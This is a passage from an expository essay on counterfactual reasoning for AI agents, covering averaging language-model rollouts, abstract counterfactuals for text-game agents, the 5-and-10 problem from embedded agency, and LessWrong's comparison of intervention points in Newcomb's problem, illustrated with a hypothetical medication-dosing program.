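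It doesn't always give the right average. Liu and colleagues ran each type of action only once per decision point, with the language model set to choose its most probable output at each step. If the medication program did the same, it would try only the most probable dose, 6 ml, and value "more than 5 ml" at 4 when the average is −0.8. A single random sample doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues show that training a controller on single random runs can make it prefer an action that usually does slightly better but occasionally does much worse. Averaging many random runs would correct the mistake in the medication example.

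In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent would have done in a different situation. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 means facing the animal. Methods based only on the text of the choice make option 2 more likely. Pona and colleagues instead classify hiding as cautious, estimate the probability that the agent would be cautious with the lion, and divide that probability among the cautious options according to how likely the agent was to choose each one. The medication program could use the last step to turn "more than 5 ml" into a set of exact doses with probabilities.

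These researchers are working on other problems, and limit failure doesn't seem to be a topic in recent work on AI agents, so its relevance to their systems is an inference. They do have to decide how to fill in the details of a roughly described action, and a closest world would often be the wrong choice even where one exists.

### Agents that can prove what they will do

A different problem arises if an agent knows its own program. Suppose the medication program always gives the same output for the same input, and can prove that it will order exactly 5 ml for this patient. Then no consistent world contains the same program and input but an order for 6 ml. Unlike in a limit failure, there is no world where the antecedent is true, even though "6 ml" is exact. Changing the step size or averaging over possible doses can't help, because neither creates a world where the program orders 6 ml.

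Researchers in embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, use a choice between $5 and $10 to show how an agent's reasoning can lead it to choose the worse option. The agent looks for proofs about what it will get if it takes each sum. It treats "if I take $10, I get nothing" as an ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its if-clause is false, so the conditional is true if the agent takes the $5. The agent might find a proof of the conditional, conclude that $5 is better and take the $5, which makes the conditional true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that such a proof can exist.

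One way out is to let something about the agent be different. *Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses causal models to compare three places to intervene:

- **The action.** We set the action directly and ignore whatever normally produces it. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes.
- **The agent's inner workings.** We suppose that the agent has different circuitry. A predictor that scanned the circuitry would then have made a different prediction, so the agent takes one box.
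- **The output of the agent's algorithm.** We suppose that the calculation itself has a different result, wherever anyone carries it out. The agent again takes one box, and it also cooperates with another agent that it believes runs the same algorithm, even if neither can examine the other.

Intervening on the action or the circuitry removes the contradiction, because we no longer require the original program to produce the new action. The contradiction remains if we intervene on the algorithm's output, since a fixed calculation could not have had a different result. The agent would then need a way to reason about a mathematical impossibility without concluding that everything follows from it.

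The medication program can measure a hypothetical change to its own code by the number of characters edited. This is a whole number, so there is a minimum number of edited characters that would make the program order more than 5 ml. But if the code contains the line "dose = 5", changing the 5 to a 6 and adding a zero to make the dose 50 ml are both one-character edits.
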